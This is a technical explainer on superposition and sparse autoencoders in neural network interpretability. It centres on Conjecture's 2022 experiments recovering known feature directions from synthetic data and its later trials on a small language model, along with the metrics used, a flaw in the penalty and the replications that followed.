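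Hillar and Sommer proved that sparsity can determine the true directions under strict conditions. Suppose the directions meet the requirement above, the data have no noise, and they include k + 1 random examples of every possible combination of k active features. Then any dictionary of the right size that reconstructs all the data with at most k coefficients per vector must consist of the true directions, although the order and length of its elements may differ.

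The number of examples given by the formula grows very quickly, from 10 for five features with one active at a time to about 3 × 10²⁴ for 1,000 features with ten active at a time. By comparison, Yun and colleagues used 40 million vectors. The formula's number is enough to guarantee a unique answer, but an algorithm may well succeed with far fewer examples. The theorem gives little assurance about a real language model, where the number of features is unknown and reconstruction is never perfect. It also doesn't provide a method for finding the sparse dictionary.

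### Three ways to deal with superposition

Elhage and colleagues listed three strategies for getting at the features of a model with superposition.

One strategy is to train models without superposition. This is easy in the toy networks, where adding an L1 penalty on h during training removes superposition, although the network then drops features and its error rises. For a language model of fixed size, Elhage and colleagues expected a large loss of performance, because many of its features are extremely rare and superposition lets it store them without giving each one its own dimension. They thought that architectures which run only part of the network on each token might reduce this loss. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, later gave up on this strategy after finding that neurons could respond to several features even when superposition was impossible.

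**Find an overcomplete set of directions afterwards.** This leaves the model as it is, so its performance doesn't suffer. Elhage and colleagues recognized it as a fairly standard sparse coding problem, but saw four difficulties:

- Nobody knows how many features to look for. In a model without superposition, one could count the neurons.
- The directions are not parts of the network in the way that neurons are, so there is a further step between the features and the computation that a researcher wants to explain.
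- Training no longer helps. A penalty during training can push features apart, but a method applied afterwards has to take whatever overlap it finds.
- The calculation is enormous. For a very large model, the data might be a matrix of millions of neurons by billions of tokens, and the dictionary might need a thousand or more times as many elements as there are neurons.

With one million neurons and a thousand elements for each, the dictionary alone would contain 10¹⁵ numbers. If Yun and colleagues' dictionary for BERT-base was not overcomplete, it had at most 768 elements, or about 600,000 numbers. Elhage and colleagues also pointed out that AI laboratories had built their systems to train neural networks, which is a different kind of engineering problem from learning such a dictionary.

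A developer could also combine the two approaches by reducing superposition a little during training and decoding what remains. Elhage and colleagues expected the first small reduction to add almost no error, because a slight change in either direction should have little effect if training has already settled on the amount of superposition that minimizes error. Another option was to change the architecture to make the directions easier to find, without necessarily reducing superposition.

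### The experiment they left out

Elhage and colleagues thought that all three strategies would work on their toy networks, but they tested only ways of reducing superposition during training. These included the L1 penalty and adversarial training, which trains the network on inputs altered to cause errors. Adversarial training removed superposition completely only when the alterations were unreasonably large. They did not train a dictionary or a sparse autoencoder on any network's activation vectors. They read the feature directions from W, which is possible only because the features are the network's inputs.

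Toy Models of Superposition studies a toy network that compresses many known features into a few dimensions. A footnote mentions that this network can itself be viewed as an autoencoder, but a sparse autoencoder does the opposite, expanding the crowded activation vector into many coefficients.

The original version of "Toy Models of Superposition" cited none of the transformer studies by Berend, Alammar or Yun and colleagues. A later version added a section on dictionary learning and credited earlier attempts to use the method to find sparse structure. It also traced the idea of superposition to Arora and colleagues' work on word senses.

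### From readable directions to correct ones

Even without this experiment, the toy networks made a new kind of test possible, because one can measure the angle between a dictionary element and W₃, the direction that represents feature 3. Nobody could judge whether an element that matches feature 3 is readable, since the feature is only a number that is usually zero and has no meaning.

The two tests can disagree. An element halfway between two neighboring directions of the pentagon has a cosine similarity of 0.81 with each and matches neither. In a language model, a reader might still find such a blend easy to name, just as they could name a double bar in images made of single bars. The tests also treat missing features differently. Four perfect elements for the pentagon would look like a complete success to someone who checks only the elements, even though one of the five features is missing.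 Elhage and colleagues cared about such gaps because they wanted to list all of a model's features, which is necessary for saying that a model lacks a certain feature.

Asking whether a direction is correct assumes that a correct answer exists. The toy networks have one by construction, and the later version of the paper calls their sparse structure the "ground truth" and not just a useful interpretation. It is less certain that language models have one. Elhage and colleagues found it hard even to define a feature, and provisionally defined it as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to. They also trained the toy networks to output their own features, whereas a language model learns to predict text, and they were unsure how much would carry over. They thought a language model without superposition, even one that performed poorly, could also be useful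 as a source of known features for studying ordinary models.

No such model was available in 2022, but synthetic data were enough to test whether dictionary learning could recover known directions at all. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of the company Conjecture ran that test in December 2022.

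## Recovering known features from synthetic data: Conjecture, December 2022

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge chose the feature directions themselves, rather than training a network to create superposition. They mixed these directions into synthetic activation vectors, trained a sparse autoencoder on the vectors alone, and compared its dictionary with the original directions. The two matched closely over a fairly wide range of settings. The group published this as an interim report so that others could start using the method, and Cunningham and colleagues built directly on it in 2023.

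### Making vectors from known features

The synthetic vectors have 256 dimensions, and the group used 512 features. Each feature is a random direction, generated by drawing 256 numbers from a normal distribution and scaling the resulting vector to length one.

Random directions in 256 dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The cosine similarity between two of them is typically about 0.06 (1/√256), and even the closest pair among the 512 should reach only about 0.28. Neighbouring directions in the pentagon overlap slightly more, at 0.31, and the third direction in the earlier three-feature example overlapped the other two at 0.6 and 0.8. The superposition in the data is therefore mild. Some readers of the report thought two features per dimension was too few, and the group agreed that features in real networks probably interfere more strongly.

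A reader also asked why the group had not taken the directions from a trained network like the one in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The group replied that such a network learns directions that are about as far apart as possible, that random directions in 256 dimensions are spread out in much the same way, and that using random ones avoided training another large matrix. After further comments, they were less confident that this choice was harmless.

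The next job is to decide which features are active in each vector. *Towards a Probabilistic Disentanglement of Transformer Activations Part 1* (2024), a blog post that repeats the experiment on a smaller scale, describes most of the procedure:

1. Draw 512 numbers from a multivariate normal distribution, whose random covariance matrix makes some of them tend to rise and fall together, and convert them to probabilities.
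2. Shrink the probabilities exponentially from the first feature to the last, so that some features are common and others rare.
3. Rescale them so that five features are active on average.
4. Switch each feature on or off at random, using its own probability.
5. Give each active feature a random strength between 0 and 1, multiply its direction by that strength, and add up the results.

If only features 12 and 90 are on, with strengths of 0.7 and 0.2, the vector is 0.7 times feature 12's direction plus 0.2 times feature 90's direction. There is no noise, so the data fit the dictionary learning equation exactly.

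The vectors have five active features on average. About three quarters have between three and seven, and only about 4% have one or none. Almost every vector is therefore a mixture of features, unlike in the 90% sparse pentagon, and the autoencoder has to recover the individual features from how the mixtures vary.

The exponential decay makes some of those features hard to find. *Towards a Probabilistic Disentanglement of Transformer Activations Part 2* (2024), which repeats the experiment at full size, uses a decay of 0.99 per feature. Ignoring correlations, the most common feature is then active in about one vector in 20, and the rarest in about one in 3,400. With training batches of 256 vectors, the rarest feature would appear about once every 13 batches. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge later wondered whether their own decay had been too mild to resemble real data.

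### Correlations that hardly matter

The correlations are much weaker than the description suggests. In real text, features occur together for a reason. The 2024 rerun gives the example of a feature for French text and one for words with grammatical gender. In the synthetic data, only the probabilities are correlated. Once the generator has set the probabilities, it switches each feature on or off independently, so the presence of one feature gives no further information about another. A reader of the original report pointed this out.

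Suppose two features have probabilities that always rise and fall together between 0 and 2%, with an average of 1%. This is the strongest link the procedure could produce between such features. When the first feature is active, the second feature's probability averages 1.33% instead of 1%, because the first is more likely to be active when both probabilities are high. Even a perfectly linked pair is therefore almost always active separately. If the experimenter drew the probabilities only once for the whole dataset, even this small increase in probability would disappear.

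The method's obvious weakness is with features that usually occur together, because the L1 penalty favours representing a frequent pair with a single dictionary element, as with the double bars in Hoyer's images. The Conjecture data contain almost no frequent pairs, so the experiment hardly tested this weakness. Later synthetic datasets, including the benchmark *SynthSAEBench* (2026), have substantial correlations and hierarchies among thousands of features.

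The feature strengths are also simpler than real ones, because they all come from the same range. When a reader asked why, the group conceded that they had no principled reason.

### The autoencoder

The autoencoder has the same form as the one Cunningham and colleagues later used for most of their work, but with separate matrices for the encoder (W) and the dictionary (D):

c = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Dc

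The columns of D are the dictionary elements, which the training code keeps at length one. The dictionary starts from an orthogonal initialization, a standard random scheme that makes the directions as close to perpendicular as their number allows. The basic experiment uses 512 elements, one for each feature.

Training minimises

‖x − Dc‖²/256 + a‖c‖₁/J

where J is the number of dictionary elements and a is the weight of the L1 penalty, which the experimenter chooses. The group trained with Adam, at a learning rate of 0.001 and in batches of 256 vectors. Nothing in this formula refers to the true directions. If the dictionary ends up matching them, that is a by-product of rebuilding the vectors with small coefficients.

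This case is easier for the one-pass encoder, which failed earlier on three strongly overlapping directions. If an encoder weight vector points exactly along feature 1, and feature 1 is active together with four others, all at 0.5, the reading is 0.5 plus the other four's contributions through their overlaps, typically about 0.06 in either direction. If feature 1 is absent and five others are active, the reading is typically within about 0.07 of zero. A modest negative offset in b removes most of these false readings, but it also makes the encoder miss feature 1 when it is very weak. With more features per dimension, or more of them active at a time, the false readings would grow and the same offset would lead to more errors.

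### Mean max cosine similarity

To compare the dictionary with the truth, the group used the mean max cosine similarity, or MMCS. For each true feature, it takes the cosine similarity with every dictionary element and keeps the highest. Then it averages these maxima over the features:

MMCS = (1/G) Σ_g max_j cos(D_j, F_g)

Here G is the number of features, F_g is the direction of feature g, and D_j is dictionary element j. The formula takes the maximum because the autoencoder may learn the features in any order.

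For example, suppose the true features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the learned elements are (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1). The first feature has similarities of 0.8 and 0 with the two elements, so its maximum is 0.8. The second has similarities of 0.6 and 1, so its maximum is 1. The MMCS is the average of these two maximums, 0.9.

Adding a third element, (−1, 0), which points directly away from the first feature, leaves the MMCS at 0.9, because neither feature has the new element as its best match. A second copy of (0, 1) would not change it either. Extra elements can raise the score but never lower it, so a dictionary could contain every feature and thousands of meaningless directions and still score 1. Averaging over the elements instead of the features would expose the meaningless directions. In the example with (−1, 0), the three elements have best matches of 0.8, 1 and 0, which average 0.6. The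 group knew that MMCS does not penalize redundant copies and planned to look for a better measure.

The average also doesn't show how the errors are distributed across features. A score of 0.92 could mean that every feature's match is about 23 degrees off, or that the dictionary recovered 460 of the 512 features exactly and missed the rest completely. Readers from another research team asked to see the full distribution for this reason.

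MMCS can even be higher for the worse dictionary. Suppose an autoencoder has only 256 dictionary elements for the 512 features. If it learned 256 of the features perfectly, it would score about 0.59, since each missing feature would still have some weak match by chance. If each element instead lay halfway between two features, the dictionary would contain none of the features but would score about 0.71, because the midpoint between two perpendicular directions has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with both. An MMCS close to 1 is therefore convincing, but a score in the middle of the range is hard to interpret.

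Tristan Hume of Anthropic, who worked on *Toy Models of Superposition*, replied to the report that his team had been using a similar measure based on the distance between vectors. This measure can handle elements of different lengths but lacks an easy-to-read scale from 0 to 1.

### How low is a bad score?

A score needs a baseline. The 2024 rerun supplies some by applying other methods to vectors with the same number of dimensions and features.

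| Method | MMCS, uncorrelated features | MMCS, correlated features |
|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Independent component analysis | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| k-medoids | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| k-means | 0.56 | 0.59 |

Independent component analysis looks for directions along which the data vary independently. The other two methods divide the vectors into clusters. K-means represents each cluster by its average, and k-medoids represents it by one of its members. *Towards a Probabilistic Disentanglement of Transformer Activations Part 2* reports that the k-medoids software was unstable, so the two k-medoids scores may mean little.

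The scores in the first two rows are no better than chance. With 256 random perpendicular directions, the best match for a typical feature would have a cosine similarity of about 0.18. PCA can return at most 256 directions here, and they are about as close to the true features as random ones. The limit on the number of directions only partly explains this low score, because PCA would have scored about 0.59 if it had found 256 features and missed the rest.

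Pierre Peigné, who worked under Sharkey's supervision, found another useful baseline while trying to speed up training. *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders more quickly* describes his experiments on 128-dimensional vectors with 256, 512 or 1,024 features. Before training, a dictionary with the usual orthogonal initialization scored below 0.30, again about what chance predicts. When he filled the dictionary with vectors taken from the data, it scored about 0.65 with no training at all. Each data vector is a mixture of features, but one feature dominates in some of them, and MMCS counts only the closest match for each feature.

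A score of 0.6 on data like these is therefore not evidence that an autoencoder has separated any features. Trained autoencoders scored far higher, and Peigné's reached 0.99, which corresponds to an angle of about 8 degrees between a typical feature and its match.

### What the autoencoder recovered

With 512 dictionary elements for 512 features, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge recovered the features well at penalty weights between about 0.03 and 0.3. At lower weights the autoencoder used too many elements at once, and at higher weights it used too few, or none if the weight was high enough.

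They also varied the size of the dictionary, since researchers studying a language model don't know how many features to expect. Dictionaries with 512 to 4,096 elements, or one to eight times the number of features, recovered the features almost completely. Beyond that, the MMCS fell slowly. This was encouraging because it suggested that researchers could simply choose a dictionary that was too large. But MMCS does not measure what the extra elements do, and this matters most when comparing dictionary sizes. A dictionary of 4,096 elements has at least 3,584 that no feature needs, and the score would be the same whether those elements were dead, duplicates of real features, or blends that matched no feature but were always active.

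When the penalty was too low, the autoencoder reconstructed the vectors accurately from directions that did not match the features, so good reconstruction was a poor guide to recovery. As with the pentagon, perpendicular directions are enough for perfect reconstruction. With non-negative coefficients, this takes 512 dictionary elements, two pointing in opposite directions along each of the 256 coordinate axes. The MMCS of this dictionary on the Conjecture features would be about 0.19.

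The L1 penalty discourages such a solution. For a vector with five features active at 0.5, the coefficients sum to 2.5 with the true features but about 14 with the coordinate axes, because nearly every coordinate is nonzero. However, the true features don't give a perfect reconstruction with a one-pass encoder, which can't recover their coefficients exactly because the features overlap. If the penalty is small enough, the axes' perfect reconstruction outweighs their larger coefficients, and they have the lower total loss. The penalty therefore has a lower limit even in data without noise.

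In the 2024 rerun, the two measures disagreed in a similar way. It covered 96 autoencoders, half trained on data with correlated features and half on data without. They used six penalties from 0.01 to 0.18 and dictionaries from a quarter of the true size to 32 times the true size. Reconstruction was better on the correlated data, but recovery was slightly worse. The post also shows that some autoencoders learned a feature during training and later lost it, mostly when the dictionary was too small. More common features probably took over the dictionary elements.

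Rare features probably also account for the slow final stretch of training. In Peigné's experiments, dictionaries initialized with raw data vectors started ahead but reached 0.99 later than those initialized orthogonally. He suspected that the raw vectors mostly contained common features, so he tried starting from outliers and from vectors with the common part subtracted. Some versions were up to about 10% faster than the orthogonal start, but the results were erratic. Outlier detection helped when outliers made up 10% or 20% of the starting vectors but not at 15%, and Peigné advised against reading much into it.

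### A mistake in the penalty

The report's other main finding was that larger dictionaries need larger penalties. On a plot of dictionary size and penalty strength, both on logarithmic scales, the points where the penalty became too strong fell along a straight diagonal line.

A reader found this odd, because adding useless elements to a dictionary shouldn't change how much the useful ones are worth, so the best penalty should stay the same. The reader asked whether the loss was divided by the number of elements somewhere. The group confirmed that the penalty term was a‖c‖₁/J and corrected the original description, which had left out the division. They had divided deliberately, expecting the size of the penalty to depend less on the size of the dictionary so that they could tune the two separately. Sharkey later described this as a mistake that made the right settings harder to find, and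 recalled that Logan Riggs had noticed it during the work on the 2023 paper. Cunningham and colleagues do not divide the penalty.

The effect is easy to calculate. Multiplying the whole loss by 128 does not change where its minimum lies, and it gives

½‖x − Dc‖² + λ‖c‖₁, with λ = 128a/J

This is the standard form of the objective, where λ is how much the penalty shrinks a feature's coefficient when no other feature is active. With 512 elements, λ = a/4, so the workable range of 0.03 to 0.3 for a gives a λ of 0.0075 to 0.075, which is small compared with an average feature strength of 0.5. With 4,096 elements, the same a gives a λ one eighth as large.

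| Dictionary elements | λ when a = 0.1 | Values of a that keep λ between 0.0075 and 0.075 |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.025 | 0.03 to 0.3 |
| 1,024 | 0.0125 | 0.06 to 0.6 |
| 2,048 | 0.0063 | 0.12 to 1.2 |
| 4,096 | 0.0031 | 0.24 to 2.4 |

If recovery depended on λ alone, the best value of a would rise in proportion to dictionary size, giving a straight diagonal line on logarithmic scales, like the one in the report. Much, and possibly all, of the interaction therefore results from how the group wrote the loss. The division may also explain part of the slow decline in MMCS for large dictionaries. At a fixed value of a, the largest dictionaries had a much weaker penalty than the small ones, and a weak penalty was already known to harm recovery.

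The main result still holds, because the group searched over both settings and found good combinations at many sizes. But the advice to raise the penalty along with the dictionary size applies only to a loss with the same division. Following it with the loss in the 2023 paper would probably make the penalty too strong. The best penalty could still depend on dictionary size to a smaller degree, since a larger dictionary gives training more ways to split a feature between elements. Plotting the same results against λ would show how much of this dependence remains.

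### Why the result surprised them

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge had not expected such a simple method to work. They thought an autoencoder might well find directions that reconstructed the data with a low loss but had little to do with the features, and a couple of other researchers they asked were no more certain. The coordinate-axis dictionary shows that the worry was reasonable. For the method to succeed, the true features must give the lowest loss of any dictionary, or very close to it. Gradient descent must also find them, even though the problem is not convex and could have many poor solutions.

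The group pointed to two pieces of theory. The first is in *High-Dimensional Data Analysis with Low-Dimensional Models*, a 2022 textbook by John Wright and Yi Ma, whose third chapter proves that minimising the L1 sum can recover sparse coefficients. Cunningham and colleagues also cite the book as theoretical support for the claim that an L1 penalty can recover ground-truth features. But the chapter assumes the directions are already known, as compressed sensing does, so it supports the choice of an L1 penalty but doesn't show whether an autoencoder can learn the directions.

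Even with known directions, the guarantees depend on how much the directions overlap. One standard result covers every combination of k active features as long as

k < ½(1 + 1/μ)

where μ is the largest overlap between any two directions. With the closest pair at about 0.28, the right-hand side is about 2.3, so the result covers two active features at a time, while the Conjecture data have five on average. Results for random directions are more generous. The quantity k log(n/k) from compressed sensing is about 23 for five active features out of 512, so 256 dimensions are enough unless the constant in front of it is larger than about 11. Both results also assume a method that solves the minimisation problem for each vector, which a one-pass encoder only approximates.

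James Whittington and colleagues showed in 2022 that units each come to respond to a single underlying factor if their activity cannot be negative and both their activity and weights are kept small. This result is closer to what the autoencoder does, because it concerns what a network learns and not only how to find coefficients. However, their proof assumes that the factors vary independently, and it does not cover data with more factors than dimensions. The factors in the Conjecture data are only weakly correlated, so they nearly meet the independence condition, but the data were designed to have more factors than dimensions.

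Hillar and Sommer's theorem covers unknown directions and superposition, but for five active features out of 512, its formula gives a sample size of about 1.7 trillion vectors. Theory therefore made the outcome plausible but could not predict it. The experiment itself provides the evidence that ordinary training finds the true directions from a realistic amount of data, but only for data with small overlaps, no noise and nearly independent features.

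### Noise instead of a penalty

The group also tried replacing the L1 penalty with random Gaussian noise added to the training data, and the network still learned sparse activations. Trenton Bricken (2023) and his co-authors had argued, in a paper that first appeared in 2022, that the need to cope with noise can make neurons sparsely active. A network trained to rebuild a clean input from a noisy copy is called a denoising autoencoder.

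Roughly speaking, noise has this effect because every encoder unit picks up some of it, and every active unit passes it into the reconstruction. If only five of 512 features are present, leaving the other 507 units on adds error without adding information. The network therefore does better with offsets that keep a unit at zero until its reading is clearly above the noise.

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge combined different amounts of noise with different L1 penalties, using 512 elements and a simpler dataset in which all features were equally common and uncorrelated. Denoising autoencoders recovered the features too. The group had hoped that a little noise would make the penalty easier to choose by widening the range that worked, but the two settings had little effect on each other. Noise also had a narrower workable range than the penalty, and the MMCS was usually very slightly lower than with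 the penalty alone. They left noise out of their other experiments to avoid tuning a second, more sensitive setting.

This result makes it less likely that recovery depends on a special property of the L1 sum. Two quite different ways of keeping most units inactive led to the same directions, as expected if the features are the only sparse explanation of the data. But the noise experiment used the easiest dataset in the report, so it is weaker evidence about recovering rare or correlated features.

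### Replications and parallel work

Conjecture owned the original code, and the group did not publish it with the interim report. In 2023 Hoagy Cunningham and Logan Riggs wrote and released their own version, based partly on data-generating code by Peigné. Their plots of MMCS against penalty and dictionary size reproduced the original pattern. They refer to this work in *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers*, where they move on to small language models. Bricken, by then at Anthropic, and Adam Shai also replicated the toy experiments.

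These replications make it unlikely that the original succeeded because of a programming error. They provide much less evidence about whether the method works on other kinds of data, since Cunningham and Riggs generated their vectors the same way. Peigné's variations test the method a little more broadly. With 1,024 features in 128 dimensions, or eight per dimension, his autoencoders still exceeded an MMCS of 0.95, but training took so long that he left this case out of his later comparisons. *Towards a Probabilistic Disentanglement of Transformer Activations Part 1* uses only six features in three dimensions, few enough to draw. Its autoencoders recovered most of the features, while PCA reached an MMCS of 0.42, and they made most of their progress in the first few rounds of training.

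Hume wrote in his reply that Anthropic had recently been doing very similar work, also training autoencoders by gradient descent to find sparse codes for activations. His team had used synthetic data with equally common, uncorrelated features, and had put more effort into improving the training method and applying it to real data. They had also tried one-layer networks trained on handwritten digits. The true features of such a network are unknown, but a researcher can inspect each direction as an image, much as Olshausen and Field did with photographs. Anthropic had not published these trials, so the two groups seem to have developed the same method independently within a few months of *Toy Models of Superposition*.

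The Conjecture report traces sparse coding to Olshausen and Field and to signal processing in the early 2000s. It does not cite Yun and colleagues, who had applied the same mathematics to BERT the year before. In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues described the BERT study as similar to their approach and the Conjecture report as the work that had motivated it.

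## The same autoencoders on a small language model, and how to judge success without an answer key

On synthetic data, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge could choose the penalty weight a and the dictionary size J by checking which settings recovered the known features. They couldn't do this on a language model, whose features are unknown, and good reconstruction had already proved a poor guide. They therefore looked for signs of good recovery on the synthetic data that they could measure without knowing the features. The Conjecture report proposes three: the number of dead units, the shape of the losses, and the agreement between dictionaries of different sizes. If some property of real data made one of them misleading, the other two might still point to the right settings. However, the group had tried all three on the same kind of synthetic data, so a property missing from those data could make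 all three misleading.

### Dead units

A unit is dead when its coefficient is zero on all recent data. It normally stays dead, because ReLU passes no gradient back to a unit whose output is zero. If a dictionary has fewer elements than there are features, every element can reduce the reconstruction error, so training should keep them all in use. Surplus elements mostly add to the penalty, so training should make them dead. The largest dictionary without dead units would then have about as many elements as there are features.

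This worked well on the synthetic data, which had 512 features. Dead units almost never appeared in dictionaries of up to 512 elements, but began to appear when the dictionary was larger or the penalty too high. The largest dictionary with no dead units at the highest penalty had 512 elements, and its penalty of a = 0.177 was well inside the range of 0.03 to 0.3 that gave the best recovery.

The number of units counted as dead depends on how long one waits for them to activate. On synthetic data, the group called a unit dead if it stayed at zero for 500 batches, or 128,000 vectors. If the rarest feature is active in one vector in 3,400, it appears about 38 times in that period, so a unit that represents it would not be counted as dead. Features of real text could be far rarer, and for the language model the group waited 3,000 batches, or 768,000 vectors. A unit for a feature that occurs once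 in a million tokens would still have a 46% chance of being counted as dead.

The opposite mistake is also possible, because a unit that responds to even one vector counts as alive. *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, which repeats a later and larger experiment, reports no truly dead units but a cluster of units that were active extremely rarely. A dictionary with no dead units may therefore still contain elements it doesn't need.

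### Flat stretches in the losses

The group also plotted the two parts of the loss against the penalty weight. The reconstruction loss hardly changed over a range of weights, then jumped. The L1 loss had a similar flat stretch before it fell to zero, when the penalty had made every element inactive. The autoencoder had recovered the features at the weights where the two flat stretches overlapped. The group called this "loss stickiness".

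A rough calculation shows why a dictionary of true features would still reconstruct vectors accurately under a stronger penalty. The penalty shrinks each active coefficient by about λ, which is 0.075 at the top of the workable range. With five active features, the squared error from shrinkage is at most about 5 × 0.075², or 0.028, which is less than 2% of a typical vector's squared length of about 1.67. The loss rises steeply only when the penalty starts to remove whole features from the reconstruction.

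To search over dictionary sizes as well, the group took the logarithm of each loss, standardised it across all the settings they had tried, and added the two. The resulting plot showed clearly where the penalty became too strong, but the right dictionary size was much less obvious. A rise in one loss can cancel a fall in the other, so the sum can stay flat while both losses change. The standardised values also depend on which settings the experimenter included. When a reader complained about the plot, the group agreed that looking at the two losses separately would be better.

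Hume replied that his team at Anthropic had seen clear bends in the loss on synthetic data but had not yet found any on real data. The loss can be a poor guide even on synthetic data. In a harder test in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), three types of autoencoder explained 67 to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features.

### Agreement between dictionaries

For the remaining check, the group trained dictionaries of different sizes from different random starts and compared them. They measured agreement with the MMCS again, using the smaller dictionary in place of the true features. The group reasoned that two dictionaries that match have probably both found the features, because a dictionary can be wrong in many different ways and there is only one correct answer.

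With 512 features, they expected the following:

- **The smaller dictionary has 512 elements.** It contains all the features, and so does any larger one, so the match is nearly perfect. The larger dictionary's surplus elements don't matter, because nothing has them as its closest match.
- **The smaller dictionary has fewer than 512.** It learns blends of features, or only the most common ones, and the agreement is lower.
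- **The smaller dictionary has more than 512.** Its surplus elements die while pointing in arbitrary directions. The larger dictionary's dead elements point in other arbitrary directions, which pulls the average down.

Suppose the two dictionaries have 1,024 and 2,048 elements in 256 dimensions, and that half of the smaller one matches perfectly while the other half consists of random directions. The best match for a random direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.21 by chance, so the average is about 0.61, compared with 1 for a dictionary of the right size.

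The group reports that agreement on the synthetic data peaked where they expected. But a dictionary that is too small can also have high agreement. If 256 elements learn the 256 most common features, each has a perfect match in a larger dictionary, and the agreement is 1 even though half the features are missing. This may have happened here. A reader who worked through the plot thought agreement was highest at 256 elements, half the right number.

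### Can two runs agree on a wrong answer?

Different runs can all learn the same wrong dictionary if the loss favours it, because they share the same data and the same loss. For example, every run would tend to learn the same blend of two features that nearly always occur together, and comparing the runs would make the blend look like a single feature. The argument that there is only one way to be right doesn't rule this out, because it relies on different runs making different mistakes.

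In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) give a case in which training moves away from the correct dictionary. They used five perpendicular features, the first of which tended to be active together with each of the other four. Their autoencoder kept only the largest coefficients in each batch instead of using an L1 penalty, so they could set the average number of active units directly. They set it to 1.8, slightly below the true average of 2, and started training from the correct dictionary. Training mixed some of the first feature into the dictionary elements for the other four. They also proved that when the number of active units is too low, the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum of the reconstruction error. This is true whatever the random start, so separate runs could easily share the error.

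Different runs can also agree on a wrong answer by copying the MLP neurons. If a neuron's activations are mostly positive, a dictionary element that points along that neuron's axis can copy it. Two dictionaries that copy all the neurons would agree perfectly without separating the meanings of a polysemantic neuron. Logan Riggs found a dictionary like this while studying Pythia-70M, a public language model with 70 million parameters. In *(tentatively) Found 600+ Monosemantic Features in a Small LM Using Sparse Autoencoders* (July 2023), he shows that most of its elements were correlated with just one neuron each.

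Agreement between runs is still useful under good conditions. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, trained autoencoders from five random starts on synthetic data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, three of them active at a time. They matched dictionary elements one to one between runs. During training, agreement between runs closely followed recovery of the true features. An autoencoder that kept exactly three coefficients per vector reached a recovery score of 0.97, while a standard one reached 0.63, and agreement between runs showed this difference without using the true features. But the dictionaries were the right size, the better autoencoder also had the right number of active units, and the features occurred in random combinations. These conditions rule out most of the ways runs could share a mistake.

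Disagreement between two dictionaries is stronger evidence of error than agreement is of correctness. If there is one correct dictionary and two dictionaries of the right size differ substantially, at least one must be wrong. Two that match could still share the same errors.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest a check that needs only one dictionary. It measures the average absolute cosine similarity between the dictionary's elements, which is higher when the elements all contain a bit of the same feature. In a synthetic dataset with 50 features, of which 11 were active on average, this similarity was lowest when the autoencoder also used 11.

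### The trial on a language model

To test the autoencoders on real activations, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge trained their own language model on Wikipedia text. It had six layers, 31 million parameters, a residual stream of 256 dimensions and 1,024 neurons in each MLP. They trained autoencoders on the MLP activations, with dictionaries of up to 102,400 elements, and published the results for the second layer, which they presented as roughly typical of the others.

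| Measurement | Synthetic data | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Dead units | appear above 512 elements, or when the penalty is too high | none, even with 102,400 elements |
| Combined losses | peaks where the penalty suits the dictionary size | a sharp drop near 1,024 elements, but no clear peak |
| Agreement with larger dictionaries | highest near the right settings | never above about 0.4 |

The layer has 1,024 neurons, so a dictionary with at least 1,024 elements can copy the activations almost perfectly by using one element per neuron. The drop near that size may therefore have little to do with features.

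An agreement of 0.4 is low but above chance. In 1,024 dimensions, the best match for a random direction among 102,400 others would have a cosine similarity of about 0.14. The average could mean that every element's closest match was about 66 degrees away. It could also mean that 30% of the elements matched perfectly and the rest only by chance, which would be a much better result.

The lack of dead units is hard to interpret because the group divided the penalty by dictionary size. At the same penalty weight a, the penalty on each unit was a hundred times weaker in a dictionary of 102,400 than in one of 1,024, so it put much less pressure on surplus units to die. The group tried a range of penalty weights, which would offset at least some of this difference.

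They suggested seven reasons why the language model might look so different from the synthetic data:

- The dictionaries were still too small.
- The elements had not finished changing, even though the losses had nearly levelled off.
- A feature of a language model may not be one fixed direction, but a spread of directions.
- Real activations may contain noise that no dictionary can remove.
- MLP activations are usually positive, while the synthetic features pointed in all directions.
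- The synthetic data had only two features per dimension.
- The synthetic features had unrealistic correlations, or differed too little in how common they were.

Most of these are easy to test by changing the synthetic data, for example by adding noise or shifting each feature's direction slightly from vector to vector. The problem is more serious if features have no fixed directions, because then there is no single correct dictionary to recover.

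One reader suggested applying the method to data that clearly have few features, such as a dozen clusters of points, to see whether the three checks would falsely indicate a large dictionary of features. The group had not run this control, so nobody could know how the checks behave when there is little or nothing to find.

### More than 100,000 features?

If dead units appear as soon as a dictionary has more elements than the model has features, and a dictionary with 102,400 elements has none, the model must have more than 100,000 features, or about 400 for each dimension of the residual stream. The group noted that this was possible in theory, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, and that it was not absurdly large for a model with a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens. They called the evidence very weak and tentative.

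The ratio of 400 is also open to question because it divides the dictionary size by the width of the residual stream, which the autoencoders were not directly reconstructing. Their inputs were MLP activations with 1,024 entries, so the dictionary had 100 elements per input dimension.

The group worried about how much compute the method would take. An autoencoder with 102,400 elements and 1,024 inputs has about 210 million weights, nearly seven times as many as the entire language model, and it would cover only one layer. They had collected about 15 million activation vectors to train on. If large models needed proportionally large dictionaries, finding their features might take more compute than training the models had. This made building models without superposition look more attractive to them.

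Sharkey later regretted giving the number. Many people had read too much into it despite all the qualifications, and he thought it would have been better to leave out the number or the language-model results entirely. He called those results underwhelming and strongly suspected that the autoencoders had not trained for long enough. The number depends heavily on training time, because surplus elements take time to die. The group had already noticed that, oddly, dead units did appear in the model's first layer in dictionaries of around 10,240 elements. They wondered whether the larger dictionaries would also have developed dead units with more training.

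### A much smaller model

In *Minor sparse coding update*, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge describe a second attempt from January and February 2023. They shrank the language model's residual stream from 256 dimensions to 16, which left 64 neurons in each MLP, and studied the third of the model's six layers. They also made the synthetic data harder, with 512 features in 64 dimensions. Feature frequencies now followed a power law, so a few features were common and many were rare.

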